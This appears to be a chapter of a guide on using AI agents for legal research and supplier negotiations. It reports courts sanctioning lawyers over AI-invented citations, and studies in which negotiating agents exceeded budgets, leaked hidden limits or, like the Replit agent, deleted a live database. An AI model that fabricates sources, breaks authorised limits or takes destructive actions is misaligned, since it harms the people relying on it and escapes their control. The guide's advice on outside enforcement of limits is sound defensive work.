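One of the most severe penalties fell on a client, Affable Avenue. Flycatcher had sued the company in a trademark dispute in a New York federal court, and in June 2025 Affable Avenue's lawyer asked the court to dismiss the suit. Of the 60 cases in his brief, 14 didn't exist, and he had attached false quotations to others. By his account, as reported in National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), which quotes the rulings, he found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but never checked the citations himself.

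Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered him to explain. His reply blamed "sophisticated AI hallucination mechanisms" and referred to *Fahrenheit 451* and the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal, according to Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation*. The judge concluded that AI had apparently written the reply too, and it contained another false citation. A few days before the August hearing, he submitted another brief that cited another case that didn't exist.

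In February 2026 Failla found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith. She wrote that she did not oppose the use of AI for legal research, but that he would have broken the rules simply "by submitting cases without reading them". She struck out his client's submissions and entered a default judgment, so Affable Avenue lost without a ruling on its defence. In October she also ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the attorney who had reported the false citations.

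Affable Avenue had hired someone to check the law, but in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon dispute over a family winery, a client may have done the legal work. Mondaq's *Use Of AI-hallucinated Cases Results In $100K In Penalties* reports that one of the clients had allegedly prepared the briefs personally. Three of the briefs cited 15 cases that didn't exist. The court ordered two lawyers to pay more than $100,000 in penalties and dismissed the clients' claim.

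### The case for using these tools

The owner's late order is worth less than $5,000, and a lawyer's research could cost a large part of that. Without an agent, she would probably do no legal research and would either guess or accept whatever the supplier told her.

Many people with far more at stake can't pay a lawyer either. Willison (2025) quotes Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who finds it unsurprising that they turn to free or cheap AI tools when most Americans can't afford legal representation. *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits* (Thubron) reports that people without lawyers brought 16.8% of non-prisoner civil cases in US federal courts in fiscal 2025, up from a long-term average of about 11%. Michael Scudder, a federal appeals judge, wrote that AI offers "great promise" for access to justice.

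More lawsuits don't necessarily mean more justice. After a Minnesota man's handwritten complaint failed, he used ChatGPT and Claude to produce a typed one and 50 further filings, and the court dismissed that case too. But AI use is now so common that the failures in Charlotin's database can't be typical of it. Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of this year's civil suits in two Californian counties, excluding debt collection, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). A false citation also doesn't always lose the case. The Louisiana judge who fined the lawyer for Claude's quotations still granted part of his motion.

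The tools are also getting better at avoiding invented sources. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, first reported by Nature, in which the newest models almost never cited academic papers that don't exist. The analysis hasn't been peer reviewed and didn't cover court decisions. If legal citations improve in the same way, a larger share of the remaining errors will be misread cases, which the owner is least able to catch.

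She can still use the agent to reduce her legal fees. It can find the three or four closest decisions on each side, and she can confirm that they exist, check the quotations and mark where the facts differ from hers. She can then take these decisions, the contract and her emails to the supplier to a lawyer and ask whether she may cancel this order. The lawyer will need to check for later decisions and may know of a better case, but can start from a specific question and a short file. Until she has the answer, she should not cancel or let her agent claim in the negotiation that she has the right to.

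## Setting the limits and writing the instructions

The owner of the pump-repair firm has learned from the searches that her yearly quantity is 1,200 seals and that a rival supplier has quoted $9.50 each in orders of 500. She would rather stay with her current supplier, whose seals she knows, if it lowers its price. Before her agent asks for a lower price, she has to turn her findings into set points and write the agent's instructions.

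### From the outside option to the limit

The owner's outside option is now to switch to the rival at $9.50. She would first test its seals, which in this invented case costs $300. Spread over a year's purchases, the test adds 25 cents a seal:

limit = $9.50 + ($300 ÷ 1,200) = $9.75

Below $9.75 it is cheaper to stay, and above it, cheaper to switch.

Suppose, however, that the agent overlooked $0.40 a seal in freight when it read the rival's quote, so the rival's seals really cost $10.15 in the first year. The agent obeys its limit and turns down the present supplier's final offer of $9.80 because it is five cents too high. The owner switches as planned and pays 35 cents a seal more than the offer her agent refused, or $420 over the year. If she discovers the freight charge before switching, and her present supplier still sells to her at $10.00, the mistake costs her $240.

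Other assumptions also change the limit. The table changes one at a time:

| Assumption | Limit |
|---|---|
| The rival charges $9.50, and she spreads the test over one year | $9.75 |
| She spreads the test over three years with the rival | $9.58 |
| The rival's seal has a one-in-five chance of failing the test, which would leave her paying $10.00 | $9.85 |
| She counts the handling and holding costs from the price-break calculation | $9.89 |
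| The rival adds $0.40 in freight | $10.00 |

In the last case, going on as before is cheaper than the rival, so the rival is no longer her outside option. The other cases span 31 cents, or $372 a year, and she can't settle them all precisely. For simplicity, the rest of the example uses $9.75.

If the limit is too high, the agent may accept a deal that is worse than switching suppliers. If it is too low, the agent may refuse a good deal, but she can often correct that mistake because she tells the agent to send her the supplier's best offer before it ends the talks. If the agent refused an offer of $9.80, for example, she would have a reason to read the rival's quote again.

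She may also be tempted to give the agent a stricter limit than her real one. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain that a principal often does better by bargaining through someone less eager for a deal than she is, and that in theory she can make an AI agent as reluctant as she likes. But the supplier can do the same, and Hadfield and Koh warn of a "race to the bottom" of this kind. Suppose the supplier would really sell at $9.20 but tells its agent $9.50, while the owner would really pay $9.75 but tells hers $9.40. The agents break off without a deal, although any price between $9.20 and $9.75 would have suited both sides. Together they lose a surplus of 55 cents a seal, or $660 a year.

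### Target, opening offer and concessions

An agent given only the limit has no reason to refuse $9.74, so the owner also sets a target, the price she hopes to get. She doesn't know the supplier's limit, but she knows that the rival charges $9.50 for 500 seals and $9.20 for 2,400, so a target of $9.25 is ambitious but not absurd. The opening offer has to be lower to leave room for concessions, so she chooses $8.75, which is 12.5% below what she pays now.

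The deadline and the pace of concessions complete the plan. Pace matters because a buyer who raises her offer quickly gives money away, while one who raises it slowly may lose the deal. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, gave software agents formulas for this. In a simplified form, the one based on time is:

offer in round t = opening + (t ÷ T)^(1/β) × (limit − opening)

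- **t** is the current round, and **T** is the last one, here round ten.
- **β** (beta) sets the pace. At 1, the offer rises by the same amount every round. Below 1, it rises mostly near the deadline, and above 1, mostly at the start.

In round five, half the time has gone. With β = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the agent has conceded 0.5² = 0.25 of the dollar between its opening offer and its limit, and it offers $9.00. With β = 2, the exponent is one half, so the agent has conceded the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71, of that dollar and offers about $9.46.

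| Round | Late conceder (β = 0.5) | Steady (β = 1) | Early conceder (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.76 | $8.85 | $9.07 |
| 3 | $8.84 | $9.05 | $9.30 |
| 5 | $9.00 | $9.25 | $9.46 |
| 7 | $9.24 | $9.45 | $9.59 |
| 9 | $9.56 | $9.65 | $9.70 |
| 10 | $9.75 | $9.75 | $9.75 |

The result also depends on how the supplier concedes. Suppose the supplier starts at $10.00 and comes down eight cents a round towards its limit of $9.20. The owner's agent makes the first offer in each round, and each side accepts once the other's offer is at least as good as the one it was about to make. The agent that concedes late then gets a deal at $9.39 in round eight, while the one that concedes early gets a deal at $9.52 in round six, which costs the owner $156 a year more.

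If the supplier's clerk loses patience and ends the talks after round five, the late conceder will have offered only $9.00, which is below the supplier's limit, so there is no deal. The early conceder's $9.46 would have been enough and would have saved the owner about $350 compared with switching. She should choose the slow pace only if her outside option is acceptable and the supplier is likely to keep talking.

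All three columns end at the limit. A supplier that knew this could refuse everything until round ten and collect $9.75, so the agent must not reveal the deadline or the schedule. A purely time-based schedule also does not adjust to what the other side does. Faratin and colleagues therefore let an agent mix several tactics, such as imitating the counterpart's concessions, and give more weight to the time left as the deadline approaches.

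A general-purpose language model doesn't follow a concession formula unless its instructions contain one, and even then it may calculate the offers incorrectly. The owner can instead work out the ten prices in a spreadsheet and list them in the instructions. Afterwards she can compare them with the offers in the log.

### Delivery and warranty

Suppose the supplier proposes two packages. Offer A is $9.35 a seal with delivery in six weeks and a six-month warranty. Offer B is $9.55 a seal with delivery in one week and a twelve-month warranty. Both prices are under the $9.75 limit, so an agent given only that limit takes A. Whether A is better depends on how much waiting five more weeks would hurt a firm whose customers have broken pumps.

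Faratin and colleagues start from a scoring method by the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa. Each term gets a score between 0, for the worst value the principal would consider, and 1, for the best. She then gives each term a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and adds up the weighted scores:

total score = (price weight × price score) + (delivery weight × delivery score) + (warranty weight × warranty score)

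The owner considers prices from $8.75 to $9.75, delivery times from one to six weeks and warranties from zero to 24 months. She gives price a weight of 0.60, delivery time 0.25 and warranty 0.15.

| | Offer A | Offer B |
|---|---|---|
| Price score | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Delivery score | 0 | 1 |
| Warranty score | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| **Weighted total** | **0.278** | **0.445** |

B is clearly better by her own weights. But few people can say whether delivery should have a weight of 0.25 or 0.35, and a weight means nothing without the range it applies to. The full price range is a dollar a seal, or $1,200 a year, and has a weight of 0.60. A weight of 0.25 for the five-week delivery range is therefore worth $500 a year, or $100 a week. If she narrowed the price range to 50 cents and kept the same weights, a week would be worth only $50, although nothing about her business had changed.

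It is easier to state the values in dollars from the start. Her weights imply $100 a year for each week of delivery time and $12.50 for each month of warranty. The rival, her outside option, delivers in two weeks with a twelve-month warranty, so she measures from there:

yearly cost = (1,200 × price) + freight + $100 × (weeks − 2) − $12.50 × (months of warranty − 12)

Her limit of $9.75 on the rival's terms works out to a yearly cost of $11,700. Offer A costs $11,695 a year and offer B costs $11,360. Offer A's price is 40 cents below her limit, but the whole package saves her only $5 a year compared with switching.

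Knowing these values also lets an agent find trades. If the supplier has seals on the shelf, sending them in one week instead of six might cost it $80 a year, while the owner gains $500. That would cost the supplier less than a price cut worth the same to her, but an agent with only a price limit has no reason to ask for faster delivery. Some terms need no bargaining because both sides want the same thing. Faratin and colleagues recall a case of Raiffa's in which a police union and a city hall discovered that both wanted the police commissioner fired and quickly agreed to it.

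If the owner only adds up the dollar values of the terms, she counts every week of delay at the same cost, which is wrong when the firm is about to run out of seals. A sixth week costs little when 300 seals are in stock, but it stops repairs when there are only 50. She therefore keeps a strict maximum delivery time as well as the dollar values, and lowers it when stock is low.

### How much the instructions matter

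*Agentic Interactions*, by Imas, Lee and Misra, gives the most direct evidence on what happens when ordinary people write such instructions. In the experiment, each participant wrote a "strategic playbook" for an agent that would sell a used 2020 Toyota Camry and another for an agent that would buy it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each deal divided a surplus of $4,000. If the agents didn't agree, neither side got any of it. Participants received a thousandth of the average surplus their two agents won, so an average of $2,000 paid $2. They could run as many trial negotiations as they liked before submitting their instructions.

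eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* compares 299 people whose AI agents bargained over a car for up to 12 rounds with 304 people who negotiated over the same car in person, in real time. Everyone had the same facts and the same goal, so differences in taste couldn't explain differences in results. eLLMo sells simulated customers, so it benefits from the idea that a carefully written description controls an AI model's behaviour.

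The agents' results varied at least as much as those of the human negotiators, even though the agents were built on the same model. eLLMo reports that the variance was 16.5% higher and that about 14% of the agents' deals split the surplus evenly, compared with 35% of the deals between people. Some of the agents' deals left the seller with almost nothing.

Each agent faced many others, so the researchers could estimate how much of the difference in results depended on who had written the instructions. According to *Agentic Interactions*, Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk that Imas gave in January, the individual authors accounted for 73% of the variation. Their measured characteristics, including demographics, personality and negotiating experience, explained 16.9%, and a numerical representation of the instructions' text explained 63%. These percentages overlap and can't be added, because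 an author's personality affects the results through the text. The agents received no information about their authors.

eLLMo reports that women did worse than men when they sold a car themselves, but that agents instructed by women did better at selling than agents instructed by men. A person's record as a negotiator may therefore be a poor guide to how well they will instruct an agent.

Imas and colleagues call the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's own goal "machine fluency". eLLMo describes it as whatever the measured characteristics do not explain, but *Agentic Interactions* states that people's characteristics do predict it. Switching to better models had little effect on the results. Newer models may behave differently, and Bronevetsky's notes suggest that the differences may shrink once developers train agents specifically to negotiate.

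The 73% is high partly because little except the instructions could vary in the experiment. Every car had the same price range and every agent ran on the same model. In the seal market, suppliers differ in their costs and stock, so the owner's wording would account for a smaller share of the differences in price. The figure also doesn't show which wording works.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* seems to conflict with the car experiment, because it found that instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once the analysis allowed for sellers' asking prices. Both results can be true, since Project Deal compared styles of bargaining, while the car experiment measured the effect of the entire text, including any opening offers and rules for conceding. An asking price is also part of what a person tells an agent, so removing its effect removes one of the main ways in which instructions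 could work. Anthropic had its model Claude interview each of the 69 participants and used the answers to write the agents' instructions, which probably evened out differences in writing skill. With so few people, the analysis could also have missed a modest effect of tone. Together, the experiments suggest that the owner should work on numbers and rules before worrying about how tough her agent sounds.

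### What the instructions leave out

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't cover everything that could happen, and nearly all contracts are. Hadfield and Koh apply the idea to instructions for AI agents, since nobody can list every preference in advance. With a human employee, a principal can partly fill the gaps through pay and supervision, and the employee usually knows what the business needs. An AI agent doesn't respond to a bonus, and nobody can directly observe what its training has led it to pursue. Imas and colleagues call the resulting risk "specification hazard". The agent may follow its instructions and still pursue something other than what the principal wanted, as when the owner asked for the lowest unit price and the agent recommended buying two years' worth of seals.

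According to Bronevetsky, participants in the car experiment learned that a bad prompt sets only strict boundaries, such as a minimum and maximum price, and that a good one describes the overall goal and the strategy. The playbooks had to work for various prices, so a fixed number could have been wrong in the next negotiation. But the owner's instructions cover a single purchase, so they need her limit as well as the goal and the strategy.

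Some gaps arise because people can't put their preferences into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared written instructions with examples of people's choices. The 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a certain payment or a chance at a larger one, and then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 only the person's choices and another only the instructions. Each copy then predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs.

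The copy given the choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy given the instructions was right 71% of the time. A copy with no information about the person was right 65% of the time, so the choices added nine points and the instructions six. Two well-chosen examples were enough to match the written instructions. Obvious choices, where one lottery was clearly better, were less useful than difficult ones.

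The written instructions did worse mainly because people had left things out. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while those Claude wrote from the same people's choices averaged 1,546. A copy using Claude's instructions was right 73% of the time. The main results held when the researchers used GPT-5.4, but the instructions GPT-5.4 wrote from people's choices were no better than the human ones.

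Choices gave better predictions for 46% of the participants, and instructions for 28%. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the better agent to act for them, which is not significantly better than chance. The experiment used lotteries with a few possible payments. A supply contract has more terms and less certain consequences, so the percentages don't carry over to it. But the owner can easily use the same method, and using both choices and instructions saves her from guessing which suits her.

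The agent can help her work out what a week of delivery time is worth by asking whether she prefers $9.50 with delivery in two weeks or $9.45 in three. If she takes the faster delivery, the agent lowers the three-week price until she switches. If she switches at about $9.42, a week is worth eight cents a seal, or roughly $100 a year. Two or three such questions for each term give her the numbers in the yearly-cost formula without her having to choose any weights. The agent should then write out the rule it inferred from her answers so that she can correct it.

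If the examples and the written rule conflict, the model may choose between them without telling the owner. Ellis and Huang gave agents both examples and written instructions. When the two favored different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. The owner should resolve any contradiction herself before the talks begin.

### A sample instruction sheet

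The owner's instructions to the agent could read as follows, with the late conceder's prices:

1. Agree terms with our present supplier for 1,200 seals over the next twelve months, same manufacturer and part number, in orders of about 200.
2. Aim for the lowest yearly cost, which may not be the lowest unit price. Yearly cost is 1,200 × price, plus freight, plus $100 for each week of delivery time over two, minus $12.50 for each month of warranty over twelve. Subtract $100 for each week under two, and add $12.50 for each month under twelve.
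3. The target is a yearly cost of $11,100. Never agree to more than $11,700 or to delivery in more than six weeks.
4. Open at $8.75 for delivery in two weeks, a twelve-month warranty and free freight. In rounds one to ten, offer $8.76, $8.79, $8.84, $8.91, $9.00, $9.11, $9.24, $9.39, $9.56 and $9.75. If you change another term, adjust the price so that the yearly cost stays the same.
5. Before each offer, work out the yearly cost of the supplier's latest proposal. Before round ten, accept it only if it costs no more than your own next offer. In round ten, accept it if it is within the limits in point 3.
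6. Don't reveal the limit, the target, the price schedule, the deadline or what other suppliers charge. Make no false statements, and don't claim that we have a right to cancel an earlier order.
7. Stop and ask me if the freight cost is missing, or if the supplier proposes a different part, larger orders, a longer commitment, different payment terms or anything else this sheet doesn't cover.
8. If there is no agreement after round ten, send me the supplier's best offer and its yearly cost before you reply.

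Hadfield and Koh leave open when an agent should fill a gap in its instructions and when it should defer to a person. The owner answers this in point 7 by letting the agent trade the terms she has put a value on and deciding everything else herself. The agent will sometimes have to interrupt her. If the supplier keeps raising the same new term, she can put a value on it and add it to the sheet.

Point 5 makes the agent do its sums in writing before it makes an offer. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then held over 180,000 negotiations. The organisers identified this kind of reasoning as one of the strategies specific to AI agents. It also gives the owner figures she can check.

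### Rehearsing with invented offers

Before the agent contacts the supplier, the owner can test the sheet on made-up offers. She writes down what she wants the agent to do with each one, then shows the agent the sheet and the offers and compares its answers with hers. In this set, every offer arrives in round ten and freight is free unless the table gives other terms.

| Invented offer | Yearly cost | Right response |
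|---|---|---|
| $9.70, two weeks, 12 months | $11,640 | Accept |
| $9.60, five weeks, 12 months | $11,820 | Don't accept; send it to the owner |
| $9.85, one week, 24 months | $11,570 | Accept |
| $9.40, two weeks, 12 months, freight "at cost" | Unknown | Ask for the freight cost |
| $9.20, two weeks, 12 months, one order of 2,400 | Outside the formula | Ask the owner |
| $9.30, two weeks, 12 months, no other seal supplier for two years | $11,160 before the new condition | Ask the owner |

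The second and third offers show whether the agent is using the yearly cost. An agent that looks only at the price would accept $9.60 and refuse $9.85. The last offer has an attractive price and a condition that the sheet doesn't mention, so it tests whether the agent stops when it should.

A wrong answer can mean that the agent misread the sheet or that the sheet is wrong. If the owner would refuse the third offer because she never makes warranty claims, $12.50 a month is too much and she should lower it. She should then test the revised sheet on new offers, because an agent can pass the old ones if she has written their answers into the sheet. As with the bearing analysis, she should repeat each test in several new sessions.

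She can also have a second agent play the supplier, with a made-up minimum price. If that minimum is $9.20 and her agent keeps settling at $9.70, the sheet needs work. Participants in the car experiment could run as many of these trials as they liked, and many still got poor results. A second agent may also be easier to bargain with than the supplier's sales manager, who has sold seals for years and knows her own limit.

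## Keeping the agent inside its limits

Under the owner's instruction sheet, her agent may not agree to a yearly cost above $11,700, which is $9.75 a seal on the rival's terms. The agent's model processes that limit along with the rest of the sheet and everything the supplier writes, and generates a reply. If the reply accepts $9.90, the sheet cannot stop it from being sent.

She can also put the limit in a separate program between the agent and the supplier. The agent proposes an offer, and the program works out the yearly cost and sends the offer only if that cost is $11,700 or less. The supplier's arguments don't affect this check because the program doesn't read them.

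*Agent Contracts* (2026), which covers limits on an agent's computing resources, calls these two methods soft and hard enforcement. Its monitor adds up the agent's usage after each action and halts the agent once it has exceeded its limit. That suits a budget that runs down gradually. But a single message can commit the owner to a year's purchases, so her program has to check each offer before it goes out.

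### How often agents break a written limit

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well agents keep to a limit that appears only in their instructions. They collected 100 real products (electronics, vehicles and real estate) with their retail prices, and had GPT-4o estimate what each had cost the seller. They drew 50 of these at random for the main experiment. Nine models played buyer and seller in every possible pairing, in about 20,000 negotiations of up to 30 rounds each.

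Each buyer had one of five budgets: 20% above the retail price, the retail price, halfway between retail and cost, the seller's cost, or 20% below cost. With the lowest budget, no deal could suit both sides, so the agents should have walked away. Short instructions told the buyer to accept only deals within its budget and the seller never to go below cost.

| Model | Buyer went over budget | Seller went below cost |
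|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

According to the paper's text, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B both went over budget more than 10% of the time, but the paper's table supports this only for Qwen. GPT-4o judged from the transcripts which price was on offer and whether the buyer had accepted it, so a few of the recorded overruns may be misreadings.

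No buyer went over a budget that was at or above the retail price. The percentages average over all five budgets, so they understate how often an agent breaks a limit that makes a deal harder to reach. The owner's limit does this, because it is below the $10.00 her supplier charges now. Sellers sold below cost most often when the buyer's budget was lowest. Qwen2.5-7B did so in almost 18.5% of the lowest-budget cases, and o4-mini occasionally did so, but only at that budget.

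The best bargainer, o3, went over budget more often than GPT-4o mini, although GPT-4o mini closed few deals and so had fewer chances to overspend. The overspending can be large. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a buyer in the experiment who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that cost about $1,000. The agent bargained the price down to $900 and bought the phone.

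### Revealed budgets and endless bargaining

Some buyer agents with a budget above the retail price paid more than retail. In a sample of these conversations that the researchers read, the trouble often began when the seller asked about the budget. The buyer had been instructed not to reveal it unless necessary, but revealed it anyway. The seller then quoted a price close to that figure, and the buyer accepted. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 didn't overpay in this way. The owner's agent can't pay more than $10.00 without breaking its limit, but if it reveals that she would pay $9.75, the supplier has little reason to offer $9.39.

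Agents with generous budgets also bargained less. They tended to accept the first price within the budget, although they were instructed to get the lowest price possible. Across the budgets tested, the largest and smallest average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points. Part of that difference probably arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can't close a deal without a discount. Still, the difference is a reason not to give an agent the firm's bank balance as its budget.

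In other negotiations, the buyer kept asking for less after the seller had named its lowest price, until the 30 rounds ran out. This happened mostly to weaker models with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B.

Zhu and colleagues also estimated what a weaker agent costs its user. When they replaced one of two DeepSeek-R1 agents with GPT-3.5 or a Qwen model, buyers with the weaker model paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with the weaker model received 7% to 14% less. These figures come from 39 cases that every pairing completed. The average price was over a million dollars, so expensive properties probably dominate the results.

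### Newer models

All nine models are now old, and the strongest recent models follow such rules much better. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, for example, flagship models such as GPT-5.2 never accepted a loss-making contract when bargaining against copies of themselves, while the oldest models often did.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports less reassuring results for agents that negotiated with several possible buyers and had to sell above a set cost. The rate of sales below cost reached 38.3% over 256 runs for one frontier model. A much smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, made the error in 7.5% of runs before it was trained for this task and in none afterwards. So a model that stays within its limit in one kind of negotiation may break it in another. The owner cannot know in advance which kind hers is, but an outside check protects her in both.

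### A check outside the model

The program needs each offer in a fixed form, with separate fields for price, quantity, delivery time, warranty and freight. It can then apply the owner's yearly-cost formula and reject a low-priced offer with slow delivery. This also means the agent doesn't have to do the arithmetic.

Checking each offer separately isn't enough if the agent can place several orders, because two agreements for the same 1,200 seals would each pass. The simulated purchasing agent in *SARC* (2026) therefore also has a rolling limit, under which orders should slow down once spending over 24 hours reaches €475,000. A person must also approve any order above €50,000 and review any new supplier. The simulation rewards the agent for spending as much as it can, which gives it a reason to break all three rules. One arrangement that *SARC* compares is an audit after each purchase, which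 records violations but doesn't prevent them.

The check is useless if the agent has another way to make an offer. It could enter $9.60 in the price field but write in the accompanying message that the firm might go to $9.90, or it could email the supplier from the firm's ordinary account. The program, rather than the agent, should therefore insert the figures into the message and block any others in the text, and the agent should have no other channel to the supplier.

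A second language model is a poor substitute for a fixed program here. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes a test in which a model's messages had to contain certain wording, some of which the model didn't know about. The messages met the requirements it knew but missed at least one of the others. A second model, given the same instructions, approved four of the five messages. An ordinary text search would have shown that words were missing. Five messages are very few, but the problem is general because two copies of a model working from the same information are likely to miss the same things.

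The system in that paper also uses fixed rules to end stuck conversations, at the third or fourth message depending on the scenario. In five deadlocked runs, a recovery step then led to a meeting in all five. The owner's ten-round deadline should also be a fixed rule in the program. The program can count the rounds and, after the tenth, send her the supplier's best offer, even if the agent would otherwise continue.

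The person in charge can't confirm that a limit works by looking at a settings page. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which presents software for capping what agents spend, reports that this software stated a limit that no code enforced. Everything an operator could inspect looked correct. The paper compares this with the Replit agent's deletion of a live database, where nothing enforced the instruction either. It recommends asking which test would fail if someone removed the enforcement.

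The owner can run such a test without reading any code. She replaces the supplier's address with one of her own and tells the agent to offer $9.90 on the rival's terms. If the offer arrives, nothing is enforcing the limit. She should then test whether the agent can offer the same price in the body of a message, and whether it can place two orders that are each acceptable but too large combined.

### Letting a formula set the price

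A stricter design lets the model write the messages but not choose the price. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, built such a system for freight brokers, who hire trucking companies to carry other firms' goods. A formula computes every offer, and a language model, if the broker uses one, only puts it into words. Two of the three researchers work for a freight company.

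The formula is the time-based one from the instruction sheet, in which β sets the pace of concessions. Nguyen and colleagues calculate β from the room for bargaining:

β = 3 ÷ spread

The spread is the gap between the opening offer and the target, as a percentage of the opening offer. With a spread of 1%, β is 3, and the broker concedes early because there is little to gain by holding out. With a spread of 15%, β is 0.2, and the broker holds firm until near the deadline.

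When freight prices change during a negotiation, the formula can produce an offer lower than the last one, and the owner could face the same problem. Suppose her agent has offered $9.24 in round seven when the rival cuts its price, and her limit drops from $9.75 to $9.50. With β still at 0.5, the formula gives $9.23 for round eight, a cent less than her last offer. A supplier could take that as bad faith. The freight system instead moves ahead to the first step on the new schedule that is at least $9.24, which here is $9.36, and continues from there. If the last offer is already above the new target, the system repeats it. A broker can do this because a separate, higher ceiling still applies, but the owner would have to decide whether to withdraw an offer above her new limit.

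The evaluation covers 115,125 simulated negotiations, but fixed rules controlled both sides in 105,000. Only 9,000 involved a language model. In 2,250 of these, an open model with 20 billion parameters set prices instead of the formula, against the same scripted truckers.

| | Formula | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that reached a deal | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Share of the price range saved, when there was a deal | 69.0% | 64.2% |
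| Times the broker lowered an earlier offer, per negotiation | 0 | 2.64 |

The difference in deals could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but the difference in savings is too large to be. However, the savings figures cover only completed deals, and the model closed many more deals with the most stubborn truckers (32.9% against 4.4%), probably at poor prices. If a failed negotiation counts as a saving of zero, both brokers saved about 44% to 45% of the range on average. The instructions never told the model not to lower an offer, so the last row is weak evidence of how well it follows instructions.

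The formula therefore did about as well as this fairly small model, and the formula's offers can't exceed the range the broker set. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how often the model went over its maximum, so the experiment doesn't show how many breaches the formula prevented. It doesn't test the model's wording either. In the remaining 6,750 negotiations, language models played the truckers, but the broker's messages came from templates.

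The design also lets the owner withhold the limit from the model, so the model can't reveal it. Since the model only words the offers, the owner could keep the limit and the price schedule in the program, rather than in the instructions, and pass the agent one price at a time. Nguyen and colleagues add that the pricing formula never takes the trucker's messages as input, which protects it against instructions hidden in them. But something still has to turn the supplier's reply into numbers. If the model records "$9.40 plus freight" as $9.40, the formula will accept an offer that needed checking.

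Suppliers can use the same design. In the simulated market of *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), fixed rules decide every price a supplier quotes and when it walks away, and a model turns each decision into chat. The rules respond to the buyer's pace, so a supplier holds firmer against an agent that concedes quickly. Pleading would not help the owner's agent against such a supplier, because the wording of its messages does not affect the price.

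### One purchase from several negotiations

An agent can easily bargain with a dozen suppliers at once, but several may accept. Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, designed a planner for a buyer who needs one item, has time for a single round of talks, and must start them all together. The planner chooses how many suppliers to approach and one price cap for all of them. Language-model agents then negotiate, but software checks each action they propose before it goes out. It blocks any price above the cap and allows only one final purchase.

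If each of m suppliers accepts with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of getting the item and the expected number of surplus acceptances are:

chance of at least one acceptance = 1 − (1 − q)^m

expected surplus acceptances = m × q − chance of at least one

In one example with 20 available suppliers, the best plan is to approach 13 at a price so low that each has only a 16.1% chance of accepting. The buyer still gets the item 89.8% of the time, but there are 1.2 surplus acceptances on average, and at least two suppliers accept in about 64% of cases. The one-purchase rule is therefore needed in most orders, but it can't always prevent trouble, because a supplier may treat a tentative yes as binding. The planner therefore counts a cost for each surplus acceptance.

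The calculation depends heavily on the suppliers' lowest prices being independent of each other. In a similar market where these prices moved closely together, the plan's expected profit fell from 0.519 to 0.042, in units of the average supplier's lowest price. A planner that accounted for this link approached four suppliers instead of 14 and earned 0.169. Seal suppliers who buy from the same manufacturer could easily have linked prices.

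Xu and Zhu tested the planner's arithmetic over 1,944 combinations of market conditions, but did not test whether language models behave well under it. They still draw a general rule from the design: "delegate language, but centrally optimize and enforce economic authority." With only two suppliers, the owner doesn't need the planner, but she does need the rule about a single purchase. If her agent bargains with her current supplier and the rival at the same time, and each agrees to supply 1,200 seals, she has bought 2,400 again.

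### Limits that others can verify

So far the limit has been private to the owner, so the supplier cannot tell whether the agent is allowed to agree to a price. Payment companies are working on limits that the other side can check. The best-known system is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses mandates. A mandate is a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised. The signature lets others verify who signed the mandate and that nobody has changed it since.

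Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure logins, describes two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the user wants to buy, and a payment mandate covers how much, when and how she will pay. Each begins as an open form containing only conditions, such as a budget, and ends as a closed form for one purchase. Google has contributed AP2 to the alliance, and Mastercard has contributed a related system for proving what a user approved.

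If the user is present, she approves the closed mandates herself. If she isn't, she signs open mandates in advance that name the agent allowed to use them, and the agent later signs the closed mandates. The merchant and the company that issues the payment credential each check the purchase against the conditions in the mandates they receive, and refuse it if it doesn't meet them. A purchase over the limit should then fail even if the owner's software has let it through.

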